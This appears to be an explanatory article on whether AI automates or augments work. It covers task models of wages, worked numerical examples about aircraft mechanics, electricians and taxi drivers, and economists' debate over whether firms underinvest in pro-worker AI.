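# Automation versus augmentation as a design choice in AI, and whether firms underinvest in augmentation

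## What does it mean for AI to automate work or to augment it?

Automation means using machines or software to do tasks that people did before, while augmentation means using technology to help people do their tasks better or take on harder or new ones. The distinction is older than modern AI, but AI makes it more pressing because a company can use the same language model to answer customers' complaints unsupervised or to draft replies for a clerk. The choice affects wages, the number of jobs and how income is divided between workers and owners. Several prominent economists think that companies and AI developers choose automation too often, and that more augmentation would make society as a whole richer. Others doubt this, and some doubt that anyone can reliably tell automation from augmentation.

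### Three tools for one mechanic

The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) explain the difference between automating and augmenting work in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, using three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. Certification requires vocational training and federal exams, which limits the number of qualified mechanics and keeps their pay higher.

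The Aviation Maintenance Automator, a hypothetical tool, uses hard-hat cameras, microphones and thermal sensors to guide an uncertified person through an inspection or repair. That person mainly needs to be handy with basic tools and willing to follow directions. Pay falls because airlines no longer need a certified mechanic's skills. The effect on the number of jobs is less clear. Airlines might hire more technicians for a while because each one gets more done, and the lower barrier to entry lets in people who would otherwise have taken worse-paid work. In the long run, though, the tool's developers want robots to do the physical work too.

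Pay and job numbers can move in opposite directions. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two clerical occupations over about four decades of computerization. Scanners and software took over the hard part of inventory clerks' work, tracking and pricing. More people could then do the job, so employment grew by 175% while wages fell by 13%. Accounting clerks instead lost the easy part of their work, filing and arithmetic. Because fewer people qualified for what remained, wages rose by 39% and employment fell by 32%. The paper finds the same pattern across 303 occupations. The Automator would affect mechanics roughly as scanners affected inventory clerks, at least until robots could do the rest of the job.

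A different tool, the AMT Assistant (AMT is the trade's abbreviation for these mechanics), is useful only to people with training. The mechanic uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes from the aircraft bay, and the software suggests tests and procedures. It also fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. The job still requires skill, and mechanics can now take on rare or complicated faults, so their pay plausibly rises. Senior mechanics may be less pleased, because juniors reach expert level sooner and start competing for the difficult work. Acemoglu and colleagues don't forecast job numbers for this tool, which would depend on how much more repair work airlines want once each mechanic works faster.

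Finally, AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, first through simulated repairs and later with live support on the job. The work requires new skills and the sector is growing, so pay and job numbers should both rise. The example assumes that nobody loses, because almost nobody does this work yet, and Acemoglu and colleagues concede that such cases are unusual. Today's trainees could themselves lose out when a better version of Liftoff is released.

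### What the words mean

A task is a unit of work that produces part of a good or service, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Finding the fault in a landing gear is a task, and so is doing the paperwork afterwards. The distinction matters because machines take over single tasks far more often than whole jobs. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, points out that a radiologist has twenty-six tasks besides reading mammograms, such as comforting a worried patient. In September 2026, when AI was much stronger, Peter McCrory, chief economist of the AI developer Anthropic, said there was still no occupation in which the company's model, Claude, had automated every task, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

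Economists also distinguish between substitutes and complements. A technology is a substitute for a kind of labor if it lowers demand for that labor, and a complement if it raises it. These terms describe effects on the labor market, while automation and augmentation describe how the work itself is done. The two distinctions are easy to confuse, and Brynjolfsson more or less joins them. He writes that when AI lets people do things they never could before, "humans and machines are complements", and that when AI replicates what people can already do, machines become better substitutes for them.

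"Augmentation" is easily confused with the narrower term "labor-augmenting technology," which economists use for technology that makes workers faster at tasks they already do, such as an electric cable stripper for an electrician. Acemoglu and colleagues treat this as one of five categories of technology and do not think it necessarily benefits workers. They prefer the term "pro-worker" technology, which covers whatever makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *There’s no such thing as pro-worker AI*, uses "augmentation" to mean labor-augmenting technology, so some of his disagreement with them is about words.

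Brynjolfsson cares about the distinction mostly because of power. He starts from the theory of incomplete contracts, in which whoever controls an asset essential to production can demand a share of the proceeds and a say in decisions. Much of a worker's knowledge is such an asset, since no employer can take it from her and sell it. As long as the firm needs that knowledge, she can hold out for better terms. Once the knowledge is in software, a company can own, copy and transfer it, and she loses that leverage. A fully automated economy could still share its output widely, but people living on that share would be in a poor position to object if the owners changed their minds. In the mechanics' case, the Automator puts the certified mechanic's knowledge into a product that somebody else owns, while with the Assistant the airline still needs the mechanic.

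A worker's bargaining power depends on how hard it would be to find someone else to do the job, not just on whether the job is indispensable. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards, who typically earn around $40,000 a year in the United States, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Schools need crossing guards, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn the work in one to three days. So the Assistant could weaken a senior mechanic's bargaining position even though airlines need mechanics, as a group, as much as ever.

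### Three tests that people run together

When someone calls a tool "augmenting", they may be answering any of three questions: whether a person or a machine performs the task once the tool is there (the task test), whether demand for the worker's skill goes up or down (the demand test), or what the designer or buyer intended (the intention test). Many writers don't separate these questions, but some do. *The Capability Ladder* (2026), a framework for updating training curricula, distinguishes automation, which happens to particular tasks, from the net fall in demand for labor that may or may not follow.

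The same tool can be automation by one test and augmentation by another. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, describe an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with CheXpert, a diagnostic tool for radiologists. Its designers built it to read scans the way a radiologist does, so by the intention test it is automation. But the radiologists in the experiment saw the software's predictions and then made the diagnosis themselves, which is augmentation by the task test. They had to make the diagnosis because CheXpert could not process the medical histories and conversations that radiologists rely on.

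The demand test does not clearly classify this case as automation or augmentation. The researchers measured diagnoses, not pay or hiring, and their result gives a hospital little reason to value a radiologist's skill more or less. The software alone outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists, yet radiologists who saw its predictions did no better on average than those who did not. Those who saw the predictions often overrode the software when it was confident and deferred to it when it was uncertain.

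The demand test is the one that matters for wages, but nobody can settle it by looking at the tool. Tadepalli goes further and argues that the effect on workers is a property of the economy, not of the technology.

### Who makes the choice

For some work there is no real choice between automation and augmentation. Nobody wants to pilot an office elevator from floor to floor, an example from Autor and Manyika, and there are tasks software can't do. But software alone could do a good deal of other work tolerably, and so could a person using software. Landing an airliner in fog is work of this kind. Engineers can build an automatic landing system that flies the plane down, or a heads-up display that projects flight data onto a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps the controls.

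That decision belongs to the developer. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in May 2026 that the company wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Tadepalli presents the line as comforting cover for plans to automate almost everything. Even if Altman means it, a company that sells a general-purpose model has limited control over what its customers do with it. McCrory, whose team is studying whether Anthropic can steer its technology toward complementing labor, said he did not know if it was possible.

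The firm that buys an AI tool also influences whether it automates or augments work. Acemoglu and colleagues describe Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that gives custodial workers step-by-step prompts and cleaning advice and checks by camera that they have finished the job. They compare it with Flex, the phone app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technologies differ little, although Empowerment Companion supports workers' autonomy while Flex enforces central control. They also admit that they cannot rule out that employers would find Empowerment Companion more profitable if they ran it like Flex. Johnson, in an account by MIT Sloan, the business school where he teaches, calls replacing people "the path of least resistance" for managers because it takes little imagination.

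Workers also choose between automation and augmentation, at least when they use the tool directly. In a January 2026 report, Anthropic classed just over half of the conversations in Claude's chat application as augmentation, meaning that the user was learning, revising something step by step or asking for feedback. Automation dominated the traffic through its programming interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Augmentation had risen slightly in both channels by February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). The gap between the channels shows that the same developer's models end up in both roles, depending on who uses them, but it doesn't prove that any given task could be either automated or augmented, because the two channels attract different users with different tasks.

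Either managers or employees can decide how a company uses AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes both automation that managers imposed and experiments that employees started. The interviewees reported few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles around AI. All 58 companies are paying Anthropic customers, so they are not representative of the economy.

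### What underinvestment would mean

When a firm evaluates a tool, it considers its private return, which is what the firm gains. The social return is the total gain to everyone, including the firm. The two differ when the firm's decision has externalities, which are costs or benefits to others.

Suppose an airline has $10 million to spend and can buy either the Automator or the Assistant. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

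| | Automator | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 10 |
| Gain to the airline | 14 | 12 |
| Gain or loss to everyone else | −3 | +5 |
| Private return, after cost | 4 | 2 |
| Social return, after cost | 1 | 7 |

The airline buys the Automator, because 4 is more than 2. If it had bought the Assistant, everyone together would have been $6 million better off. This is underinvestment in augmentation, which means spending less on it than the amount that would maximize total value. The airline spends nothing on augmentation, when the best amount would be $10 million.

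The figures for everyone else represent effects that economists discuss. The 5 is the value of skills that mechanics take to other employers. Brynjolfsson notes that a company that pays for training may get only a fraction of the benefit, because trained workers can leave, possibly for a competitor. The 3 is pay that the mechanics lose and cannot earn elsewhere. The airline's 14 includes this amount, so it is a transfer from the mechanics to the airline and does not change the total.

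The conclusion would change if the mechanics lost only $1 million and took no skills elsewhere. The social return would then be 3 for the Automator and 2 for the Assistant, so the airline's choice would also be the best one for society. There would be no underinvestment, although the mechanics would still be poorer. Showing that automation hurts somebody is therefore not enough to show that firms underinvest in augmentation. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans says Acemoglu and colleagues should identify what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution from fossil fuels.

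Acemoglu and colleagues write in the abstract published by the Brookings Institution that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, but in the abstract of their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper they make the weaker claim that these failures "may lead to underinvestment".

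## How do automation and new tasks change wages?

The mechanics' $3 million loss in the airline example was an assumption. To work out from the technology itself whether workers gain or lose, many economists use the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed from 2018 onward. In this model, a machine can raise productivity across the economy and still lower pay, and simple arithmetic is enough to see when that happens.

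### A line of tasks with a cutoff

In a simple model, everything the economy produces comes from 100 tasks, lined up from left to right by how well people do them compared with machines. Adding up columns of figures is at the left end, where machines are far better, and rewiring an old house is near the right. Machines do every task to the left of some cutoff, and people do the rest.

The cutoff depends on what machines can do and what they cost. People keep the tasks that no machine can do, and firms assign the rest to whichever costs less. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and checks ten invoices an hour costs the firm $3 per invoice, so the firm will switch to software that checks one for $2. It will do so even if the clerk is more careful, as long as the software's work is acceptable.

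Automation moves the cutoff to the right. A new task, meaning one that people do and that did not exist before a technology appeared, extends the line at the right end. In this model, moving work abroad has much the same effect as automation. For an American assembler, it makes no difference whether a robot in Ohio or a worker in Vietnam puts the phone together.

A single line and one kind of worker are a simplification, but they are enough for now. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) sets out the current form of the model in full. In it, workers belong to many groups with different skills, and each task goes to whichever group or machine does it most cheaply.

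The link to wages comes from a definition. The labor share is the part of the value of output that goes to workers, so it equals the wage times the number of workers, divided by output. Rearranging gives:

wage = labor share × output per worker

In any economy, the average wage equals the labor share times output per worker. For small changes, the percentage change in the wage is therefore roughly the sum of the percentage changes in those two parts. The task model explains what moves each part. The labor share falls when machines take over tasks (the displacement effect) and rises when new tasks for people appear (the reinstatement effect). Output per worker rises when production gets cheaper (the productivity effect).

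### Automating one task

Suppose people do 60 of the 100 tasks. To keep the numbers simple, assume that buyers spend the same amount on every task whatever it costs, so each task gets 1% of spending. Assume also that the economy has a fixed stock of machines and a fixed number of workers, all of whom find work at some wage. The 60 tasks that people do then bring in 60% of spending, so the labor share is 60%.

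Now a machine takes over one of those tasks. The labor share drops to 59%, and if output stayed the same, the wage would fall by one-sixtieth, or about 1.7%. The displaced workers have to move into the other 59 tasks, and firms will only hire them at a lower wage.

But output rises, because the machine is cheaper. If the machine cuts the task's cost by 30%, the same spending buys 1/0.7 times as much of that task, or 43% more. Since the task has a weight of one hundredth in total output, output grows by a factor of 1.43 to the power 0.01, or about 0.36%. (The full solution is nearer 0.34%, because the extra task makes machines slightly scarcer and so more expensive.) Adding the two effects, the wage falls by about 1.3%.

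If the machine cuts the cost of the task by 90%, the same spending buys ten times as much of it. Output grows by about 2.3%, which is more than the 1.7% lost to displacement, so the wage rises by about 0.6%. The wage stays the same if the machine does the task for a little under a fifth of what the worker costs. If the machine costs more than that but less than the worker, the firm still gains by buying it, but the wage falls.

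That threshold is hard to meet, and it gets harder as automation proceeds. If people did only 40 of the 100 tasks, losing one would cut the wage by 2.5%, and the machine would have to do the task for about 8% of the worker's cost just to offset that loss.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the worst cases so-so automation, which displaces workers but saves so little cost that output hardly grows. Suppose a phone system can handle a complaint for 2% less than a clerk. A firm trying to cut costs will install it. Output then rises by about 0.02%, and the wage falls by almost the full 1.7%. A machine that saved much more would be less of a threat to the average wage, because output would grow more. The savings can be small because the machine is mediocre or because the workers it replaces were already good at the job.

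### What changes when firms can build more machines

The effect of automation on wages depends heavily on whether the stock of machines is fixed. *Tasks at work* assumes instead that firms can always get more machines at the same cost. Extra demand for machines then doesn't raise their price, and labor is the only input in limited supply, so the whole gain from cheaper production goes to wages. Acemoglu and colleagues show that in this version automation always raises the average wage, in proportion to what it adds to productivity. The result also requires competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output.

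The same automated task looks quite different under the two assumptions:

| Machine's cost compared with the worker's | Labor share | Wage, fixed stock of machines | Wage, firms can add machines at constant cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% → 59% | −1.3% | +0.6% |
| 19% | 60% → 59% | 0 | +2.9% |
| 10% | 60% → 59% | +0.6% | +4.0% |

Both assumptions are approximations. Factories and data centers take years to build, so assuming a fixed capital stock is more accurate soon after a new technology arrives, and assuming a flexible one is more accurate later. The labor share falls by the same amount in both cases, because it depends only on how tasks are divided between people and machines.

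The average wage can also rise while some workers' wages fall. This happens in the example of the machine that saves 30% if firms can add machines freely and workers are split into two groups who cannot do each other's work: clerks, who do 20 of the 60 tasks, and everyone else, who do 40. When the machine takes one of the clerks' tasks, the average wage rises by 0.6%, as in the table, but wages rise by about 2.3% for everyone else and fall by nearly 3% for the clerks. The clerks lose one-twentieth of their tasks and have to share the rest, while the others keep all of theirs and benefit from the growth in output. Most of the argument about automation and wages since 1980 is about this kind of result, where some groups lose while the average slowly rises.

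In practice, some of the clerks would compete for tasks that other groups do now and push down those groups' pay. Acemoglu and colleagues call these spillovers ripple effects. They reduce the displaced group's wage loss by shifting part of it to people with similar skills.

### New tasks

Suppose that instead of losing a task, people gain one, so that they do 61 out of 101. The labor share rises from 60% to 60.4%, which raises the wage by about 0.7% before counting any gain in output. With fixed numbers of workers and machines, output rises too, because firms take up a new task only if it is worth more than it costs. A new task therefore raises both the labor share and output, while automation raises output but lowers the labor share.

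When new tasks add to the total, it takes more than one to make up for each automated task. If people do 60 of 100 tasks and one is automated, adding one new task for people brings the labor share only to 59.4%, because there are now 101 tasks. Getting back to 60% takes two and a half new tasks. If a new task instead replaces one that machines did, one is enough to make up for an automated task.

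New tasks are the standard explanation for why the labor share has not fallen steadily towards zero, even though machines have been taking over work since the eighteenth century. The share rose in the United States during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, and today it is higher in rich countries, which have automated more, than in poor ones. Acemoglu and colleagues, in the paper with the three mechanics' tools, consider whether side effects of automation, such as the jobs it creates in building and repairing machines, could explain this. They conclude that these effects are real but fairly small, at least in the United States since the Second World War. They attribute the pattern mostly to new kinds of skilled work and cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

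New tasks can arrive too late for displaced workers, though, and go to other people. British handloom weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, and the railway and clerical jobs that eventually raised British wages came too late for most of them. In the United States between 1940 and 1980, new kinds of work were spread across occupations in roughly the same proportions as existing work. After 1980, automation mostly affected production and office jobs, while new work appeared largely in professional, technical and managerial occupations that often require a degree.

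### Five kinds of technology

Few real technologies are pure automation or pure task creation. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore sort technologies into five kinds and illustrate four of them with the example of an electrician. A plus sign means the technology raises the thing in the column heading.

| Kind of technology | Example | Output per hour | Value of workers' expertise | Labor share | Good for workers? |
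|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand stripper | + | + or − | About 0 | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric cable stripper | + | + or − | About 0 | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | + | − | − | No |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fiber optics, lighting and heating that respond to who is in the room | + | + | + | Yes, unambiguously |
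| Expertise-leveling | Clip-on sensor that reads blood oxygen | + | + or − | + or − | Ambiguous |

All five raise productivity, so productivity alone cannot distinguish the good cases from the bad. The labor share column follows from the task model, in which the share changes only when tasks move between people and machines or new tasks appear. A better cable stripper therefore leaves it unchanged.

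The worked example left out the scarcity of skills, which the expertise column adds. Scarcity is why air traffic controllers earn more than crossing guards. The cable robot hurts electricians in two ways. It removes demand for their labor and, like the Automator with the mechanics, it makes their training in laying cable worthless wherever they go next. If anyone could learn to lay cable in an afternoon, only the lost demand would matter. Hollywood screenwriters' reactions to two technologies fit this pattern. They welcomed word processors, which automated retyping, but in 2023 they went on strike, partly over AI, which threatened to automate writing, the skill they are paid for.

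Expertise-leveling technology lets less expert workers do tasks that once required more expertise. Before the clip-on oxygen sensor, someone had to draw blood, a laboratory technician had to analyze it, and a doctor or nurse had to interpret the result. Now a medical technician reads a number off a screen. This benefits the technician but is less good for the people who used to do the work, unless they can move on to harder cases.

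#### How a better tool can lower pay

Labor-augmenting tools help workers get more done, but they can either raise or lower wages. An electrician who is the only one in town with an electric wire stripper earns more, but may not keep that gain once every electrician has one.

Suppose the electricians all install 10% more cable in the same hours. To sell the extra work, they have to accept a lower price. If the price falls by 5%, each electrician brings in 1.10 × 0.95, or 4.5% more than before. If it falls by 15%, each brings in 1.10 × 0.85, or 6.5% less. The larger fall is plausible when customers don't buy much more at a lower price. Cheaper wiring, for example, is unlikely to lead a customer to build a second office block.

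*Tasks at work* uses an estimate from Danish manufacturing in which buyers respond only weakly to the price of a task. At that estimate, the electricians must cut their price by about 17% to sell 10% more, so the direct effect on them is a loss of about 9%. Under the earlier assumption of equal spending on every task, the lower price would exactly cancel the extra output. The electricians also share in the economy's overall gain, as everyone else does, but most of the benefit of the better tool goes to other workers, who now get cheaper wiring.

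These losses are small compared with those from automation. In the same chapter, Acemoglu and colleagues simulate technologies that change the work of high school dropouts, each raising the economy's productivity by 1%. A better tool for their existing tasks lowers dropouts' wages by about 2% and raises other groups' wages by 2% to 3%. Automating their tasks lowers their wages by almost 22% and raises college graduates' wages by 8%. A technology that made dropouts better at every task, including ones other people do now, would raise their wages by 2%, because they could compete for more work.

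The two papers do not quite agree about capital-augmenting technology. In the simpler version of the formal model, where groups do not compete for each other's tasks, making machines better at tasks they already do raises every group's wage. The pro-worker paper calls the effect on pay ambiguous. The difference seems to come from its example, a cable stripper. In the formal model a machine does a whole task by itself, but an electrician has to hold the stripper, so a better one makes the electrician faster. Acemoglu and colleagues more or less admit this when they write that labor-augmenting and capital-augmenting technology are "not fundamentally distinct" for their purposes. A better server in an unstaffed data center would fit the formal model and be less of a threat to workers.

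#### Are new tasks really good for everyone?

Arguably, only new-task technology is unambiguously good for workers, because none of its effects hurt them. It raises productivity, increases the share of work done by people, and creates demand for expertise that few people have yet. Because nobody did the task before, nobody loses it to a newcomer. Electricians who learned to plan fiber-optic networks, for example, did not take that work from anyone.

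Acemoglu and colleagues go slightly further than the model supports when they write that such technology "creates only winners", because a new task can lower the wages of workers who don't get it. Suppose the clerks have 20 of 100 tasks, the others have 40, and the numbers of workers and machines are fixed. If the others get one new task, the clerks have 20 tasks out of 101, so their share of spending falls by 1%, and their wages rise only if output grows by more than 1%. If people can do the new task for 30% less than it is worth, output grows by only about 0.35%, and the clerks' wages fall by roughly 0.6%. *Tasks at work* says more carefully that new tasks "tend to raise" the wages of all groups, and always raise those of the groups that get them.

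A new job title also doesn't guarantee good pay. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. The occupations were new in a sense, but most adults could learn them quickly, and the pay was low. The pro-worker paper treats these jobs as closer to "more work" than to "new work". That is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion that new tasks raise wages partly true by definition, since jobs that don't reward expertise hardly count as new.

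### What happened to American wages from 1980 to 2016

In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu and colleagues also apply the model to data on 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the country. They estimate what share of its tasks each group lost to automation and gained from new work between 1980 and 2016. They infer the losses mainly from falling labor shares in industries that bought robots, specialized machinery and software, and the gains from new job titles. On average, workers lost 19% of their tasks to automation and gained 22% through new ones. Workers without a college degree lost between 20% and 30%, while graduates lost much less and gained more.

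When the researchers consider both measures together, a group with 10 percentage points more task displacement had wages about 12% lower, relative to other groups, and worked about 8% fewer hours per person. A group with 10 points more new tasks had wages 8.5% higher and worked 26% more hours. The two measures account for 67% of the differences in wage growth between the groups. This is a correlation, and it concerns only relative wages, so it doesn't show whether pay fell in the groups that lost more tasks or just grew more slowly.

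To get at actual pay, the researchers fill in the rest of the model, including the ripple effects and the growth in output:

| Source of change, 1980–2016 | Effect on the average real wage | Share of the differences in wage growth between groups that it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | +4.4% | 55% |
| New tasks | +7.1% | 9% |
| Other productivity growth within industries | +15.4% | 7% |
| Higher markups of prices over costs | −3.9% | 1% |

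Automation raised the average wage by 4.4% over 36 years, which is very little for a technology that took over about a fifth of people's tasks. It raised college graduates' wages by 17.6% but lowered those of high school graduates by 4.3% and of people who had not finished high school by 8.1%. Without ripple effects, in which displaced workers compete for other groups' tasks, those losses would have been 10.1% and 16.2%. New tasks raised every group's wages, but they raised educated workers' wages more and so slightly increased inequality.

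The comparison between 4.4% and 7.1% deserves some caution because it depends on how much money the researchers assume each automated or new task saved or earned. For automation they use 30%, a figure from studies of industrial robots in American factories, and apply it to software and everything else. They have no direct estimate for new tasks, so they use 30% again "for symmetry", though they think the true figure is probably higher. If it were 15%, the gain in average wages from new tasks would be about half as large, and smaller than the gain from automation. The estimates of who lost and who gained depend much less on this assumption.

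The researchers acknowledge that the model also fails in places. Its four sources of change add up to 23% growth in the average real wage, but actual growth, adjusted for the changing makeup of the workforce, was about 5%, so something else held wages down.

The model leaves a bigger gap in explaining employers' demand. The American workforce became much better educated over the period, and the growing supply of graduates should have lowered their wages relative to other workers'. Their relative wages rose instead, so demand must have shifted towards graduates by far more than the rise in their wages alone would indicate. Automation explains only 14.5% of that shift and new tasks about 2%, while around 82% is unexplained.

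People who lost tasks also left work in much larger numbers than the model predicts. Under standard estimates of how people respond to pay, a 1% fall in demand for a group's labor should lower its wages by at most 1% and its hours by at most 0.5%. In the data, wages fell by about 1.25% and hours by about 1.4%.

*Tasks at work* suggests that both puzzles arise because its model assumes perfectly competitive labor markets. In real labor markets, some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, which can lead firms to automate more and can increase the wages workers lose when they are displaced. The data also end in 2016, before language models spread, so they show how robots and ordinary software affected American wages. The paper leaves open whether AI will create new tasks at the same rate.

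## Can the same tool automate one person's work and augment another's?

Map software on phones took over navigation, the part of a taxi driver's job that was hardest to learn. This was automation for trained drivers but closer to augmentation for the many newcomers who could now drive passengers for money without having learned that skill. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) generalize from cases like this in *The Turing Transformation*. Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu had urged AI researchers to stop copying human abilities and build tools that do what people cannot. Agrawal and colleagues reply that the researchers' aim matters less than whose skill the machine replaces, since replacing a scarce, well-paid skill can help everyone who lacked it. In *Do we want less automation?* (2023), published in *Science*, the same economists write that automation and augmentation "are not polar opposites".

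### The taxi drivers

Since 1865, London's taxi drivers have had to pass a test on the city's streets known as the Knowledge, and most study for it for three or four years. A phone now gives the same directions for free. Uber and Lyft combined such directions with software that matches drivers to passengers, which let almost anyone with a car do a taxi driver's work. Agrawal and colleagues cite research showing that taxi drivers' wages fell. They also report that the United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and that by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone.

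That comparison probably exaggerates the growth in work, because a head count treats someone who drives on Saturday nights the same as a full-time driver. Acemoglu and colleagues instead use a government survey, in which the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose 170%, from 288,971 in 2000 to 780,371 in 2018, although the text of their paper says about 60%. Their average earnings fell from 67% of the national average to 55%. Some of this fall may come from newcomers who worked fewer hours, so it doesn't show how much an established driver lost. Map software isn't responsible for all of the fall, because ride-hailing companies also let people drive without a medallion, the permit that some American cities require for a taxi.

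### When do workers gain overall?

Agrawal and colleagues adapt a model by Acemoglu to show when automating a scarce skill raises workers' total pay. In the model, a job consists of two tasks, each useless without the other. Here the tasks are navigating, which takes training, and driving, which most adults can do. The example below uses their structure with invented numbers.

A trained driver spends half the day finding the way and half driving, and completes 10 trips at $20, which brings in $200. Untrained people are so slow at finding the way that no firm hires them as drivers, and they earn $60 a day in other work. There are 100 trained drivers and 200 other people. Then software becomes available that finds the way for $4 a trip. Everyone can now drive all day, which would mean 20 trips each, but people learn from doing both tasks together, so splitting up the job reduces the number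 of trips. Suppose it halves the number. Each of the 300 people then makes 10 trips and brings in $160 after paying for the software.

| | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 100 trained drivers | up to $200 a day | up to $160 |
| Each of 200 other people | $60 in other work | up to $160 |
| All 300 together | up to $32,000 | up to $48,000 |

The amounts in the table are marked "up to" because drivers and firms bargain over the money. A trained driver who used to get the whole $200 loses $40, the others gain as much as $100 each, and the gap between them disappears. Agrawal and colleagues call this a Turing Transformation, in answer to Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap.

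The result depends on many people lacking the skill. In Acemoglu's version, everyone is trained. With only the 100 trained drivers, switching to the software would cut the total from $20,000 to $16,000, leaving drivers and firms worse off as a group. But firms could still threaten to switch, and Agrawal and colleagues note that this threat can lower skilled workers' pay even if no firm uses the software.

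It also matters who gets the gains. In the example, passengers take three times as many trips and still pay $20. If the extra trips pushed the fare down to $10, every driver would earn $60, the newcomers would be no better off than before, and passengers would get the benefit. Drivers would earn the same if the fare held at $20 and one company controlled the software and charged them $14 a trip, but the company would get the benefit. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that AI's owners might have enough market power to do this. Their model shows that automation can help most workers, but it doesn't show that it usually does.

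They see similar possibilities in medicine. Diagnosis sets doctors apart, and software that diagnoses well would threaten their pay. The United States had 760,000 doctors in 2021 and 3 million registered nurses, who could take on more of a patient's care if they had a reliable diagnosis to work from. Whether they may do so depends partly on the law, and the American Medical Association has for decades opposed letting nurse practitioners do more of what doctors do. The same software could therefore augment nurses' work in one place and leave it unchanged in another.

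Agrawal and colleagues also argue the reverse, that tools which do things no person can do may widen inequality. Their examples are computers and the internet, which raised the pay of educated people most. This half of the argument is weaker, because computers also did bookkeeping and filing that clerks used to do. If that counts as automation, the same history supports Acemoglu. The three economists concede that computers are hard to classify, and they take this as support for their view. The difficulty does support the claim that the labels are hard to apply, but it also leaves them without a clear case of augmentation worsening inequality.

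### Does spreading a skill make it worth less?

Acemoglu and colleagues agree with much of this account of taxis. They say that the newcomers vastly outnumber the incumbent drivers and evidently preferred the work to their alternatives. They still decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker, because it reduced the market value of incumbent drivers' expertise and lowered their pay. Agrawal and colleagues focus instead on the people who gained an opportunity.

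Gans, writing alone in 2026, argues that this second standard contradicts itself. To count as pro-worker, a tool has to expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because few people have it, as Autor himself has written. If a tool gives a capability to more people, the price of that capability tends to fall. Gans points out that education does this too. People who could read and write did very well when few others could, and they lost that advantage once schools taught everyone, but nobody concludes that universal education is bad for workers.

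The price of a skill depends on both need and scarcity, so the definition is not quite a contradiction. A technology can increase the need for a skill without giving the skill to more people, as fiber-optic networks did for electricians. Gans's objection applies to expertise-leveling tools, which Acemoglu and colleagues already class as good for some workers and bad for others. They also say that a technology can be socially desirable without being pro-worker.

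But the objection does apply to most of the tools they recommend. One is an assistant that Schneider Electric built for electricians and engineers, which reportedly halved the time needed to write maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to raise pay, but add that it could let more people do the work. Another is a search tool at the US patent office that finds earlier inventions similar to a new application. They consider it pro-worker if examiners use it to make deeper comparisons, but perhaps not if examiners only do the same job faster. So calling a tool "pro-worker" is often a forecast about the labor market, which no one can check by looking at the software.

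The comparison with education also has a weakness. A woman who learns to read can take that skill to any employer, while a driver who follows an app depends on the app's supplier. That difference matters a great deal in Brynjolfsson's account of bargaining power. But Gans's problem remains, because the clerks who could read still lost their premium.

### Which part of the job the machine takes

Autor and Thompson's work on expertise explains much of the taxi case without classifying it as automation or augmentation. They focus on whether a machine takes over the expert or the inexpert part of a job. Taxi drivers, like the inventory clerks in their study, lost the expert part, while the accounting clerks lost the inexpert part.

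It isn't obvious which of these is better for workers. Multiplying the changes in employment and pay that Autor and Thompson report gives a rough idea of the total paid to each occupation. For inventory clerks, whose expertise lost value, the total more than doubled (2.75 × 0.87 = 2.4), while for accounting clerks it fell by about 5% (0.68 × 1.39 = 0.95). The calculation ignores changes in hours, and warehouses might have needed more clerks anyway. Machines automated tasks in both occupations, and some people benefited in each: accounting clerks who kept their jobs, and people who could now become inventory clerks.

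Machine translation also affects different people differently. Acemoglu and colleagues report that employment of professional translators in the United States has fallen modestly, and they expect the best ones to stay in demand for diplomacy and books. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study in which machine translation raised eBay sellers' exports by 17.5%. The same tool therefore replaces some routine translators, leaves diplomatic interpreters with work, and helps sellers who speak only one language sell abroad.

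### From tasks to jobs

Even for a single worker, labeling each task as automated or augmented may not show what will happen to the job. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* contrasts two occupations that do similar work. A well-known 2013 study put the chance of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%, yet the US Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts 1.6 million of them and projects 5% growth through 2034. It projects a 6% fall for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. Recording transactions is easy to separate from the rest of a job. An accountant also interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit and carries the legal responsibility, and these are hard to hand over separately.

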